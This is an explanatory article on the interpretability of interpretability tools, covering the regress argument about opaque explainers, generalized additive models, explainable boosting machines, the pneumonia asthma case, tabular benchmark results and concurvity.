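# When a nonlinear interpretability tool itself needs interpreting

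## How an interpretability tool can become a second black box

Interpretability is the branch of machine learning research that tries to explain how a trained model produces its outputs. A deep neural network may contain billions of numerical parameters, which an automatic procedure adjusts until the network does well on examples. Nobody can tell from looking at those numbers why the network gives one answer and not another. Researchers call such a system a black box because people can see what goes in and what comes out but cannot follow the steps between.

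The target model is the model someone wants to understand or audit. An interpretability tool is a model or procedure whose output is meant to help people understand how the target model works. Some tools are as simple as a table of weights. Others are large neural networks, so the person using them has a second black box to understand.

Many of the larger tools work on the inside of a neural network. The network computes in stages called layers, and each layer produces a list of numbers, called an activation, that the next layer takes as its input. In a language model, the list can contain thousands of numbers for every word or word fragment. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes activations as rich in information but opaque to a human reader. It presents a tool, developed at the AI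 company Anthropic, that turns an activation into a few paragraphs of English. The tool consists of two language models that both start as copies of the model being studied, and its output sometimes includes verifiably false claims about that model's input.

Demand for these tools is rising. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2, one of Anthropic's newest models, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. An auditor who reads only the model's text therefore sees less of how it reached its answer.

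### A loan score in parts

Suppose a bank scores loan applicants with this formula, where income is in thousands of dollars a year and the debt ratio is the share of income that goes to repaying debts:

score = 50 + 0.5 × income − 40 × debt ratio − 6 × late payments

The bank lends to anyone who scores 40 or more. An applicant who earns $40,000, has a debt ratio of 0.5 and has paid late twice gets 50 + 20 − 20 − 12 = 38, so the bank refuses the loan. The four numbers that add up to 38 are a decomposition, a description of a prediction as a combination of separate parts. They show the applicant that one fewer late payment would have raised the score to 44. Researchers decompose activations similarly, by writing the long list of numbers as a sum of simpler lists and hoping that each one stands for one recognizable thing.

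Lipton (2016) noted in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* that the American company FICO trained its credit models by logistic regression, which adds up weighted inputs, as the formula does, and then converts the sum into a probability. FICO gave interpretability as a reason for using it.

If the bank uses the formula itself, the formula is both the model and its explanation. *AI and the need for justification (to the patient)* defines a model as inherently interpretable if people can tell from its structure how it reaches decisions, and the formula fits this definition. Now suppose the bank uses a neural network instead, and an auditor later fits the same formula to imitate the network's scores. The formula is then a post-hoc explanation, which is an explanation that a separate method produces for a finished model. LIME, a well-known method of this type, fits a simple model to the target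 model's behavior near a single prediction. *Beyond Transparency* (Durán, 2026) repeats an example in which a classifier predicts that a patient has the flu, and LIME lists sneezing and headache as evidence for the prediction and the absence of fatigue as evidence against it.

The formula can now be wrong about the network, so the auditor has to measure its fidelity, or how closely the tool's account matches what the target model does.

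### Why designers leave the straight line

The bank's formula is linear. It multiplies each input by a fixed weight and adds up the results, so a late payment costs six points whether it is the second or the tenth:

s = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

An additive model keeps the sum but gives each input a curve of its own, called a shape function:

s = b + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₙ(xₙ)

The first late payment might now take off ten points, the second two, and any further ones none. A linear model is the special case in which every curve is a straight line. An additive model is still fairly easy to show to a person, since one graph per input contains everything it does. Those graphs are no longer enough once a model has interactions, which are effects of two or more inputs together that differ from the sum of their separate effects. Nonlinear covers everything that is not linear, from one bent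 curve to a network with billions of parameters, so knowing only that a tool is nonlinear gives a reader little idea of how hard it will be to understand.

Whether a model is linear also depends on what counts as an input. According to Lipton, FICO's inputs were yes-or-no indicators for ranges of quantities such as the debt ratio. A weighted sum of these indicators is linear in the indicators, but it is a step function of the debt ratio itself.

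Designers add curves and interactions because a simple description misses part of what the target does. *Can a Transparent Machine Learning Algorithm Predict Better than Its Black Box Counterparts?* puts the general pattern this way: with large samples, prediction usually improves as modelers add subtler effects, and the model becomes harder to interpret. When a tool imitates another model, the cost of simplicity appears as lost fidelity. Take a target that subtracts eight points from applicants who have both a low income and high debts, and otherwise ignores these two facts. If all four combinations are equally common, the additive description with the smallest average squared error looks like this:

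| Applicant | Target model | Best additive description |
|---|---|---|
| Neither low income nor high debts | 0 | +2 |
| Low income only | 0 | −2 |
| High debts only | 0 | −2 |
| Both | −8 | −6 |

The best additive description accounts for two thirds of the variation in the target's scores, but it is wrong in every row. It shows a bonus that the target never gives and a penalty for low income alone that the target never applies. An auditor who used it to check whether the bank lowers people's scores just for having a low income would get the wrong answer.

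Adding one term for the pair fixes the problem here. But a target with 200 inputs has 19,900 possible pairs and more than a million possible triples, and a neural network may use any of them. A designer who keeps adding terms to recover the missing fidelity can end up with a tool that nobody can understand.

### The regress

Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, turned this problem into a general objection. They imagine a black-box algorithm A that classifies skin cancers, and a second algorithm P that should reveal how A relates a mole's size, shape and color to a diagnosis. A person, S, looks at P's output, perhaps a heatmap or a decision tree, and comes to believe that it represents the inner workings of A. Durán and Jongsma ask what supports that belief. P might group cases in a biased way or leave out variables that matter, and for all S knows, P is as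 opaque as A. They write that "the problem has now been shifted to showing that P is transparent."

Set out in steps, and widened to cover any tool, the argument runs:

1. S cannot follow the target model A by inspecting it, and so relies on the output of a tool P.
2. That output justifies a belief about A only if S has good reason to think that it matches what A does.
3. Only an understanding of how P works can supply such a reason.
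4. P is too complex for S to understand by inspecting it.
5. S therefore needs another tool to explain P, and if that tool is equally complex, steps 2 to 4 apply to it too.
6. As long as every further tool is equally complex, S never reaches a justified belief about A.

Tool designers face this problem in practice. *Bypass Observation* (2026) proposes reading a language model's internal signals layer by layer as the model runs. One option in the design is a translator that condenses the signals into plain language, but the paper acknowledges that the translator would be "an additional model whose own faithfulness must be validated". Shen (2022), in *Trust in AI*, calls such cases second-order trust problems.

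Some philosophers would object at step 2. Páez (2019), in *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, argues that understanding does not require a wholly true account. Scientists learn a great deal from idealized models that are literally false, and an approximate model of a black box can help people in the same way. This argument is persuasive for someone who wants a general grasp of a system, but less so for an auditor, because a physicist who ignores friction knows what the calculation leaves out and roughly how much that matters, while the user of an opaque tool does not know which parts of its account are false.

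That leaves two ways to stop the regress. One is to deny step 4 by making the tool, or the part of it that carries the explanation, simple enough for a person to read. A readable output is not enough, because fluent English is easy to read no matter what produced it. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (2026) argues that when researchers derive text from a model's internal state, coherent language is a sanity check but cannot prove that the state is interpretable.

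Durán and Jongsma hold that P is, strictly speaking, still opaque even when people use it to make A more transparent. That seems too strong for the auditor's loan formula, which anyone can work through by hand. But reading alone ends the regress only when the thing being read is the target model itself. The auditor can learn exactly what the formula computes by reading it, but has to compare it with the bank's network on actual applicants to find out whether the network computes the same thing.

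The other way is to deny step 3, as Durán and Jongsma do, and find a test that justifies trusting the tool without anyone having to read it. Durán's later chapter distinguishes two kinds of justification. One comes from inside an algorithm, by tracing how it reached an output. The other comes from outside and rests on signs of reliability such as performance measures, the competence of the people involved and sound research practice. Shen points out that doctors rely on electrocardiogram machines without knowing how they work. An interpretability tool could earn trust in the same way, through a track record on models whose contents the testers already know. Many tools need both remedies, because a person can read some components but has to rely on tests for others.

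### Fitting, function and meaning

A tool can be opaque in different ways. A person may be unable to follow how its builders used data to fit its parameters, what function the fitted tool computes, or what its inputs and labels mean. A tool can be clear in one of these respects and opaque in another.

Facchini and Termine, in *Towards a Taxonomy for the Opacity of AI Systems*, distinguish a system's learning procedures from the model they produce. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations in Medical AI* similarly distinguishes training opacity, where experts cannot explain how the data led to the parameters, from inference opacity, where they cannot explain why an input leads to an output.

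An interpretability tool can be complicated to fit but simple once finished. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) describe an example in *Circuits Updates*, the J++ lens, which reads out concepts that a language model represents at its intermediate layers. To fit it, the researchers sort the activations at each layer into clusters and compute a Jacobian for each cluster, which is a table of how strongly later activations respond to small changes in earlier ones. They then combine the tables using learned weights, which mostly serve to discard the clusters that give poor readouts. Few users could retrace this procedure, but the finished lens is a single linear map at each layer, which applies the same fixed grid of multipliers to every activation.

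The tool of Fraser-Taliente and colleagues is nearly the reverse. Its training goal can be written in one line. One language model turns an activation into text, another turns the text back into an activation, and training reduces the squared difference between the original activation and the reconstruction. That goal doesn't require the text to be readable or true. The resulting function is a pair of language models, which nobody can follow by inspection.

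How hard a function is to understand often depends more on its size than on whether it is linear. An income tax whose rate rises at certain thresholds is nonlinear, yet people work it out on paper every year. Lipton argues that a linear model with enough inputs can be less transparent than a compact neural network. By his strictest standard, a model is transparent only if a person could step through every calculation in a reasonable time. A linear map between lists of several thousand numbers has millions of entries, so it fails that standard. Linearity does make a function predictable, because doubling the input doubles the output and the contributions of separate parts add up.

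Even a short linear formula can be unreadable if nobody knows what its inputs stand for. Facchini and Termine call this semantic opacity. They observe that the numbers inside a deep network have only an instrumental meaning, as the values that keep prediction error low. A reader can see that a formula gives a weight of 0.8 to the 2,317th number of an activation and still not know what that number represents. Weights can mislead even when the inputs have familiar names. In Lipton's example of a linear model of flu risk, the weight on vaccination may be positive or negative depending on whether the inputs also include old age, infancy and weak immunity.

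Labels raise the same difficulty at the other end of the model. Durán discusses a 2016 neural network that the computer scientists Wu and Zhang trained to sort more than 1,850 identity photographs into "criminal" and "non-criminal". It was about 95 percent accurate. When they retrained it on randomly assigned labels, accuracy fell to 48 percent, which suggests that the network had first picked up some real pattern in the photographs. But "criminal" in those data meant only that the police wanted the person or a court had convicted them, which is not a fact about faces. Making the network more legible or more accurate would not have fixed the label. An interpretability tool that labels an activation "deception" has the same weakness, because the word refers to whatever distinguished the examples its builders chose.

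## Generalized additive models and explainable boosting machines

The bank's loan score with curves in place of fixed weights is one of the simplest nonlinear models in use. Hastie and Tibshirani (1986), in *Generalized Additive Models*, put models of this type into a general form that also covers yes-or-no outcomes:

g(E[y]) = b₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₚ(xₚ)

Here y is the outcome, and E[y] is its expected value for a person with feature values x₁ to xₚ. The constant b₀ is the intercept, and each f is the shape function of one feature. A model of this form is a generalized additive model, or GAM.

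The link function g converts the expected outcome to a scale on which contributions can add up freely. For a price or a weight, g can leave the value as it is. For a yes-or-no outcome, E[y] is a probability p, which has to stay between 0 and 1, while a sum of curves can be any number. Modelers usually choose the logit, log(p / (1 − p)), whose values are known as log-odds and have no upper or lower limit. Hastie and Tibshirani mention that the logit also helps in medical work, because the population's general level of risk becomes a constant in the sum and a researcher can study separately what raises or lowers it.

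Suppose a hospital uses a GAM to predict whether patients will die. The intercept is −2, the age curve is +0.8 at one patient's age, and the blood pressure curve is +0.5 at her blood pressure. Her log-odds are −2 + 0.8 + 0.5 = −0.7. Reversing the link gives a probability of 1 / (1 + e^0.7), or about 0.33. A patient for whom both curves are zero would have a probability of about 0.12.

The contributions add up in log-odds but not in probability, so a step of a given height on the graph can mean a large or a small change in risk. Without the blood pressure term, this patient's risk would be 0.23, so the term adds ten percentage points. The same +0.5 would raise another patient's risk from 0.88 to only 0.92.

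The formula does not fix how high each curve sits. Adding 1 to the whole age curve and subtracting 1 from the intercept changes no prediction. Modelers therefore center the curves, shifting each one to average zero over the training data and adding the difference to the intercept. Caruana, Lou and colleagues point out in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* that centering also makes a model modular, because a modeler can delete a curve without pushing the predictions up or down overall.

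### Fitting the curves one at a time

A simple way to estimate an effect is to average the outcomes of patients with similar feature values. This works well with one feature, but with many, few patients are similar on all of them. If patients' values are spread evenly, an age band that holds a tenth of the patients covers a tenth of the age range. With ten features, a block that holds a tenth of the patients has to cover 79 percent of the range of every feature, so the patients in it have little in common. Hastie and Tibshirani give this as the main reason for the additive form, which only requires patients to be similar on one feature at a time.

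Their fitting procedure, backfitting, cycles through the features:

1. Set the intercept to the average outcome and every curve to zero.
2. Take one feature. From each person's outcome, subtract the intercept and the current readings of all the other curves. The remainder is the part that the other features do not explain.
3. Plot these remainders against the chosen feature and draw a smooth curve through them. This becomes the feature's new curve.
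4. Do the same for every other feature, then start again with the first, and stop when a full pass no longer reduces the error.

The smooth curve in step 3 is often a spline, a chain of polynomial pieces that join without a kink. The fitting procedure balances how closely the spline follows the data against how much it wiggles. Hastie and Tibshirani used a simpler smoother that fits a short straight line around each point, but the cycle works the same way with either.

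Backfitting needs an outer loop for yes-or-no outcomes, because an observed 0 or 1 has no finite log-odds. Each pass computes a provisional target from the current prediction, z = η + (y − p) / (p(1 − p)), where η is the predicted log-odds, p is the matching probability and y is the observed outcome. The patient with log-odds of −0.7 would get a target of about 2.3 if she died and −2.2 if she survived. Backfitting then fits the curves to these targets, giving more weight to patients whose predicted probability is near one half. The loop repeats with the new predictions.

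Hastie and Tibshirani compared straight lines with curves for predicting five-year survival in 306 women who had had surgery for breast cancer, using age, year of operation and the number of affected lymph nodes. The straight lines explained 7 percent of the deviance, a measure of error for predicted probabilities, and the curves explained 13 percent.

### From thousands of trees to one table per feature

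An explainable boosting machine (EBM) keeps the GAM formula but builds the curves from decision trees. A decision tree makes a prediction through a series of yes-or-no questions about the features. According to *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021), a 2012 study of ways to fit GAMs found that small trees, each restricted to a single feature, generally performed better. Nori, Jenkins and colleagues (2019) then released the first EBM in *InterpretML*, a free software package from Microsoft.

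The program first sorts the values of each continuous feature into bins. *Statistical Inference for Explainable Boosting Machines* (Fang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) gives the usual upper limit as 255 or 511 bins per feature. The program then treats all values in a bin as the same, so it may not distinguish body temperatures of 38.61 and 38.63 degrees.

Training is a form of boosting, which builds a model out of many small corrections, each fitted to the errors that remain. The program starts with the first feature, say age, and fits a tree to the differences between the current predictions and the actual outcomes. The tree uses only age and typically has just one or two levels of splits. It might show that patients over 67 die more often than the model has predicted so far. The program multiplies the tree's correction by a small number, the learning rate, and adds the result to the age curve.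 Then it updates the errors and moves on to the next feature. After the last feature, it returns to the first. Nori and colleagues recommended 5,000 passes through the features at a learning rate of 0.01 for the best results.

Small steps matter most when features overlap. Suppose a dataset includes the same blood test twice, and the test has a true effect of 1. At a learning rate of 1, the first copy fitted gets the whole effect. At a rate of 0.01, the first copy gets 0.01, the second gets a hundredth of the remaining 0.99, and the steps alternate until the copies reach 0.5025 and 0.4975. Their order therefore hardly affects the split, although any other division of the effect would predict equally well.

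The program also uses bagging, which means training on random subsamples and averaging the results. *Interpretable Predictive Models to Understand Risk Factors for Maternal and Fetal Outcomes* (Bosschieter, Xu and colleagues, 2023) describes two levels of bagging. Inner bagging fits several trees at each step, each to a different subsample. Outer bagging repeats the entire training process and averages the finished curves. This makes the curves smoother, and the error bars on the graphs come from the spread between the repeated runs.

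Those error bars may be unreliable. Fang and colleagues retrained EBMs on 250 resamples of artificial data with known curves and used the spread to compute intervals that should have contained the right value 95 percent of the time. The intervals contained it only 29 percent of the time with 5 features and 51 percent with 20. A variant of the algorithm that averages its trees instead of adding them came close to 95 percent, but its predictions on the same data were less accurate.

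For a dataset with 46 features, 5,000 passes produce 230,000 trees, and bagging multiplies that number many times over. Nobody could follow the process by reading the trees. But a tree that asks only about age is a step function of age, and adding step functions of age gives another step function of age. Here are three invented trees and their sum, in log-odds:

| Age | Tree 1 | Tree 2 | Tree 3 | Sum |
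|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18–49 | −0.10 | −0.06 | −0.01 | −0.17 |
| 50–66 | −0.10 | +0.02 | −0.01 | −0.09 |
| 67–85 | +0.10 | +0.02 | −0.01 | +0.11 |
| 86 and over | +0.10 | +0.02 | +0.09 | +0.21 |

After training, the program combines each feature's trees, however many there are, into one lookup table with one number per bin. It can then discard the trees. With 18 continuous features of 255 bins each and 28 yes-or-no features, the tables hold fewer than 5,000 numbers in total, which a person can view as 46 graphs. To make a prediction, the program looks up one number per feature, adds these numbers to the intercept and applies the inverse link function.

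An unreadable fitting process can therefore produce a readable function, which is its own explanation, just as the bank's formula is. This is possible because each tree is restricted to one feature. An ordinary boosted tree can split on age, then blood pressure, then kidney function, and a sum of such trees does not separate into one table per feature. Most EBMs relax the restriction slightly by adding tables for some pairs of features.

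A reader can see the shape of a curve without knowing why it has that shape. Caruana and colleagues trained a model on pneumonia patients, and its predicted risk of death jumps at age 67 and again at 86. They suggest that retirement might explain the jump at 67, through changes in activity or health insurance. The jump at 86 might occur because doctors treat patients over 85 differently, or it might be an artifact of the fitting. The graph doesn't show which explanation is right, and Caruana and colleagues propose retraining on other samples to see whether the jump persists.

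### The asthma curve

That model followed up on a project from the mid-1990s, in which researchers at several institutions tested whether machine learning could predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the others at home. Caruana and colleagues recount that neural networks were the most accurate. On one dataset, a network reached an AUC of 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression. AUC is the probability that a model assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen survivor, so guessing would score 0.5.

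Researchers on the project also tried a less accurate system that learned readable rules. One of its rules was that patients with a history of asthma had a lower risk of dying from pneumonia. The pattern was real, because hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients. If a hospital had used the rule to decide whom to send home, it would have denied these patients the care that was keeping them alive.

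The neural networks had presumably learned the same thing, and the project decided not to use them on patients. The asthma problem was fixable, for instance by removing the feature and retraining, but the researchers worried more about similar patterns they couldn't see. For example, if pregnant women also received especially aggressive treatment, the networks might have learned that pregnancy was safe. The project chose logistic regression, which had also picked up the asthma pattern, but in a single weight that anyone could find and change.

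Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues returned to one of the datasets, which covered 14,199 patients, 11 percent of whom had died. They trained a forerunner of the EBM with ten pairwise terms and curves made of boosted and bagged trees. It reached an AUC of 0.858, compared with 0.846 for a random forest (a large collection of decision trees that vote) and 0.843 for logistic regression. When they gave the model ranges that medical experts had drawn up for features such as age, its AUC dropped by about 0.01, which suggests that the steps in its learned curves captured something the experts' ranges missed.

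The asthma graph again showed a lower predicted risk. So did the graphs for chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain, patterns that had gone unnoticed in the original project. In *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, the abstract of a talk for the American Association for the Advancement of Science, Caruana says that the network from the 1990s had probably learned the patterns for chest pain and heart disease too. Nobody knew, because the rule-based system had not produced rules about them.

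The asthma curve showed that the model subtracted risk for asthma, and how much, but not why. None of the 46 features recorded the treatment that patients received after admission, and the curve would have looked the same if asthma protected people from dying of pneumonia. Only someone who knew how hospitals treat asthmatic patients could tell the two explanations apart. That person also had to consider what the model was for, because the pattern is useful for forecasting deaths among patients who will get the usual care but dangerous for deciding who should get it. For chest pain and lung disease, Caruana and colleagues only suspected that treatment was the cause, and they recommended further investigation.

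The heart rate graph showed high risk at very low and very high rates and was flat between 40 and 120 beats per minute. The researchers found no patients in that range, so the flat stretch was not based on any data, even though it looked like a finding. The records apparently gave a heart rate of zero to anyone whose pulse was normal or unmeasured, which was 91 percent of the patients.

Because each curve is separate, an expert can repair the model by hand. Caruana and colleagues suggest either deleting the asthma term or redrawing it so that asthma raises the risk. The new value has to come from medical knowledge, since the training data show asthma lowering the risk. Bosschieter and colleagues describe a similar method for race, in which modelers include it during training and flatten its curve before anyone uses the model. If the modelers left race out from the start, correlated features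 could take over part of its effect.

Even so, editing a model's terms may not remove the whole problem. Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and colleagues (2026), in *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening*, trained an EBM to identify people who had had a heart attack, using 442,067 people's answers to a US health survey. At a single cutoff, the model detected 89 percent of the cases among men but only 75 percent among women. Setting every term that involved sex to zero reduced the gap from 12.8 to 4.3 percentage points, averaged over five training runs. Bin Tareaf and colleagues conclude that most of the gap comes from other features that act as stand-ins for sex, but by their own figures the sex terms accounted for about two thirds of it. They reduced the gap to 1 point by also adjusting the intercept separately for men and women. Similarly,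 after an asthma curve is edited, the curves for wheezing or chronic lung disease could still carry part of the effect, so whoever edits it should check the predictions for asthmatic patients afterward.

### Accuracy against black-box models

In 2019, Nori and colleagues wrote that EBMs were comparable with the best methods of the time, based on five datasets and default settings. *TabArena* (Erickson, Purucker and colleagues, 2025) provides a much broader comparison, a public benchmark for predictions from tabular data with 51 datasets selected by hand from 1,053. It tested most methods, including the EBM, with their default settings and 200 random alternatives. The EBM's developers supplied the range of settings to search.

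The benchmark ranks methods by Elo, a rating system from chess. A random forest with default settings scores 1,000, and a lead of 400 points means that a method should win 91 percent of comparisons. Elo reflects how often a method wins, not by how much. A second measure, which *TabPFN-3* (2026) defines as improvability, is the percentage by which the best method's error on a dataset is lower than the given method's, averaged over all datasets. The leaderboard that Cheng, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *TabAbax*, published in the fall of 2026 has 99 entries, among them these:

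| Method | Elo | Improvability |
|---|---|---|
| Kumo-Tabular, default settings | 1,957 | 4.4% |
| XGBoost, tuned and ensembled | 1,359 | 17.8% |
| EBM, tuned and ensembled | 1,254 | 20.6% |
| Random forest, tuned and ensembled | 1,173 | 22.7% |
| Linear model, tuned and ensembled | 988 | 33.8% |

XGBoost is a popular program for ordinary boosted trees. Its 105-point lead over the EBM means that it should win about 65 percent of their comparisons, while the EBM should beat the linear model about 82 percent of the time. The leader, Kumo-Tabular, is a tabular foundation model, a neural network trained in advance on many other tables that can make predictions on a new dataset without further training. It should beat the EBM about 98 percent of the time. The claim that EBMs match the best black-box models therefore no longer holds on average, mainly because of foundation models.

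The EBM does worse when the outcome is a quantity rather than a category. On the 13 datasets with quantitative outcomes, its rating is 1,150, compared with 1,444 for XGBoost, though these ratings are uncertain because there are so few datasets.

The EBM's scores may also slightly overstate the accuracy of the version that a person would want to read. An ensembled entry combines the predictions of EBMs with different settings, and even for the default entry, TabArena averages models trained on different parts of the data. An average of several EBMs' probabilities no longer splits into one curve per feature on the log-odds scale. A reader who wants those curves would need a single EBM with one set of graphs, which would probably be a little less accurate than the average.

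Part of the gap comes from the additive form. Fang and colleagues compared carefully tuned models on datasets about wine quality, obesity and air quality, and found that EBMs beat a linear model but trailed random forests and boosted trees. They attribute the EBMs' lower performance to interactions among several features. On a small diabetes dataset, without the extensive tuning, the boosted trees soon began to fit noise, and the EBM did best.

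On some problems, the additive form doesn't measurably reduce performance. In the heart attack study of Bin Tareaf and colleagues, the EBM had an AUC of 0.843 after they removed two features that mostly reflect an existing diagnosis. The best of the other nine models, a foundation model, had an AUC of 0.844. The foundation model took 19 minutes to score 88,413 people, while the EBM took a tenth of a second. Bosschieter and colleagues found similar results in 2023 for four complications of pregnancy, where the EBM's average AUC was 0.730, compared with 0.728 for XGBoost and 0.722 for a deep neural network.

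Ties like these are weaker evidence for EBMs than they appear, because plain logistic regression scored 0.841 on the heart attack data. When a linear model comes that close, the data contain little curvature or interaction for any method to find, so they don't test how well an EBM captures either. An organization that wants to know how much accuracy it would lose by using a readable model can train an EBM, a strong black-box model and a linear model on its own data. If all three perform alike, it has little reason to use the black box, and the linear model may be enough.

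## Why equally accurate additive models can disagree

When an organization compares additive models on its own data, several may be equally accurate, but the choice between them still matters if their graphs disagree. In *How Interpretable and Trustworthy are GAMs?*, Chang, Tan and colleagues (2021) trained GAMs with several algorithms on ten datasets from medicine, finance, retail and criminal justice. They found that models with nearly the same accuracy could have very different, even contradictory, curves.

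Every algorithm favors certain kinds of curve, a tendency called inductive bias. Splines favor smooth curves. The fused LASSO additive model (FLAM) penalizes differences between neighboring values, so its curves are mostly flat. Because the EBM cycles through the features, it spreads effects across many of them. Chang and colleagues also built a sparser variant, EBM-BF, that always fits its next tree to the feature that reduces the error most. As a result, EBM-BF relies heavily on a few strong features and may hardly use the weaker ones.

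The average AUC over the ten datasets was 0.866 for the EBM, 0.865 for splines, 0.864 for FLAM and 0.862 for EBM-BF. Someone choosing by accuracy would have little reason to prefer one over another.

### A race effect that depends on the algorithm

One of the datasets, COMPAS, covers 6,172 criminal defendants in Broward County, Florida, and has six features, including race. The four algorithms had AUCs between 0.742 and 0.745, while repeated runs of the same algorithm typically varied by about 0.015. Race affected the predicted risk of reoffending in the EBM, spline and FLAM graphs but had almost no effect in the EBM-BF graph. The length of a defendant's jail stay had no effect in the FLAM model but steeply raised the predicted risk in the spline model.

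EBM-BF's race curve is flat, but race may still be related to the outcome in these data. Chang and colleagues explain that a sparse model can shift the effect of race onto stronger features correlated with it, where a reader is unlikely to notice it.

They also argue that sparse models can be unfair to small groups. EBM-BF's loss, a measure of error for predicted probabilities, was 0.49 percent higher than the EBM's overall but 6.48 percent higher for Asian defendants. However, only 31 defendants were Asian, and the loss was 2.26 percent lower for the 11 Native American defendants. Both groups are too small to support a general conclusion.

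A test on US census data provides better evidence. The task was to predict whether each of 32,561 people earned more than $50,000 a year. When Chang and colleagues removed race from the EBM, the loss rose by only 0.15 percent overall but by 5.61 percent for the 311 Native Americans. They made up about 1 percent of the dataset, so even a fairly large increase in their loss barely changed the average.

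### Missing values that look like findings

Another dataset, MIMIC-II, covers 24,508 intensive-care patients. One feature is the P/F ratio, which measures how well a patient's lungs move oxygen from the air into the blood. A low ratio is a bad sign. In the EBM and FLAM graphs, the predicted risk of death drops sharply at a ratio of 332 and then goes back up.

The drop in risk at 332 comes from how missing data was handled, not from a change in patients' lungs. Hospital staff often don't measure the ratio in healthier patients, who have a low risk, and whoever prepared the data had filled in the missing values with the average, 332. The spline model couldn't produce such a sudden drop, so it smoothed it away. Its graph looked more plausible but was wrong about more patients, because it underestimated the risk for those with ratios between about 300 and 600.

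*Missing Values and Imputation in Healthcare Data* (Chen, Tan and colleagues, 2023) examines the same problem in an EBM. The average ratio was 323.6, and the 60 percent of patients with no measured ratio were assigned that value. The drop in the curve there does little harm to the model's accuracy, because the prediction is right for this large group. But a patient whose measured ratio really is 324 has an elevated risk, and the model treats that patient as healthy. Editing the curve cannot fix this, because both groups have the same value but need different predictions.

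The flat stretch in the heart rate curve for pneumonia patients was easier to repair because missing heart rates had a separate code, zero. An EBM subtracted 0.04 from the log-odds of patients coded as zero but added 0.22 in the flat stretch, which covers the normal range and contains no patients. Chen and colleagues could therefore lower that stretch to about the level at zero. They recommend giving missing P/F ratios a separate code too.

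Chen and colleagues tried two more sophisticated methods, which estimate each missing ratio from the patient's other features, but neither solved the problem. Both gave healthy patients ratios that were probably too low, and the distortion spread from a single point to most ratios below 800. The team also wrote a program to detect suspicious spikes at a feature's average value, and it flagged 4 of the 13 continuous features.

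An algorithm that can draw sharp jumps may also draw them where none exist. The EBM's blood pressure curve for the intensive-care patients dips near 175, 200 and 225. Chang and colleagues suggest that doctors treat patients more aggressively above these round numbers. But when they kept the patients' features and generated new outcomes from a smooth spline model, the EBM still showed a drop at 175 and a jump at 225. The dips in the real data are therefore weak evidence of treatment thresholds unless hospital records confirm that those thresholds exist.

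### Concurvity

Two models can also disagree because the data do not determine how to divide an effect between features. This happens under concurvity, when a combination of other features' curves can closely approximate one feature's curve. According to *GAM concurvity measures*, a page in the documentation for the R package mgcv, which fits GAMs, concurvity often occurs when a model includes location along with other features that vary smoothly from place to place.

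Suppose a hospital's model includes a patient's temperature, t, and its distance from 37 degrees, d = |t − 37|. Each degree of distance adds 0.4 to the log-odds of dying. Since d is a function of t, either curve can carry the effect. For any number Δ, the model can use these two curves:

temperature curve = Δ × |t − 37|

distance curve = (0.4 − Δ) × d

The temperature and distance contributions always add up to 0.4 × d. The table shows three versions, with Δ equal to 0, 0.2 and 0.6, and leaves out the centering constants, which cancel. Each cell gives the temperature contribution followed by the distance contribution.

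| Temperature | Distance | Model A | Model B | Model C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35° | 2 | 0 + 0.8 | 0.4 + 0.4 | 1.2 − 0.4 | 0.8 |
| 36° | 1 | 0 + 0.4 | 0.2 + 0.2 | 0.6 − 0.2 | 0.4 |
| 37° | 0 | 0 + 0 | 0 + 0 | 0 + 0 | 0 |
| 38° | 1 | 0 + 0.4 | 0.2 + 0.2 | 0.6 − 0.2 | 0.4 |
| 39° | 2 | 0 + 0.8 | 0.4 + 0.4 | 1.2 − 0.4 | 0.8 |

The models make the same prediction for every patient, so no accuracy test on real patients can distinguish them. Yet temperature has no effect in Model A, and in Model C a greater distance from normal appears to lower the risk. If someone deletes the distance curve, Model A loses the whole effect, Model B keeps half of it, and the effect in Model C grows by half.

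Checking for correlated features would not reveal the problem. If the five temperatures are equally common, temperature and distance from 37 degrees have zero correlation, because distance increases in both directions. *Curve Your Enthusiasm* (Siems, Ripken and colleagues, 2023) reports a similar test with a feature and its absolute value. The features were uncorrelated, but their fitted curves had a correlation of 0.92.

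Zhang, Martinelli and John (2025) describe the general case in *Challenges in interpretability of additive models*. If some function h₁(x₁) is approximately equal to a sum of functions of the other features, h₂(x₂) + h₃(x₃) + …, then a modeler can add Δh₁ to the curve for x₁ and subtract Δh₂, Δh₃ and so on from the others, and the predictions hardly change. In practice the match is rarely perfect, so one division of the effect may fit the data slightly better, but noise or the choice of algorithm can easily matter more than that difference in fit. For example, the EBM's fairly even split between overlapping features is a convention of the algorithm, not a finding from the data.

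The mgcv package measures how serious the problem is. According to the R Project's copy of its manual, the package splits each curve into a part that the other terms can reproduce and a remainder. The scores run from 0 (no problem) to 1 (the data cannot identify the curve at all), and the temperature example would score 1.

Concurvity has affected research with consequences for public policy. Epidemiologists used GAMs to estimate how many deaths air pollution causes, with curves to account for season and weather, which change along with pollution. Dominici, McDermott and Hastie (2004), in *Improved Semi-Parametric Time Series Models of Air Pollution and Mortality*, recount that in 2002, as the US Environmental Protection Agency was finishing a review of the evidence on particulate matter, researchers found that a popular GAM program could overestimate pollution's effects and understate the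 uncertainty. Flanders, Klein and Tolbert (2005), in *A New Variance Estimator for Parameters of Semiparametric Generalized Additive Models*, explain that the program's default settings let it stop fitting too soon, which was easy to correct, but that its variance estimates were also up to 50 percent too small in simulations. With a variance estimate half the correct size, a 95 percent confidence interval would contain the true value only about 83 percent of the time.

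### Penalties for overlapping curves

Siems and colleagues propose discouraging concurvity during training. Their method adds a penalty to the usual prediction error:

total = prediction error + λ × average |correlation| between pairs of curves

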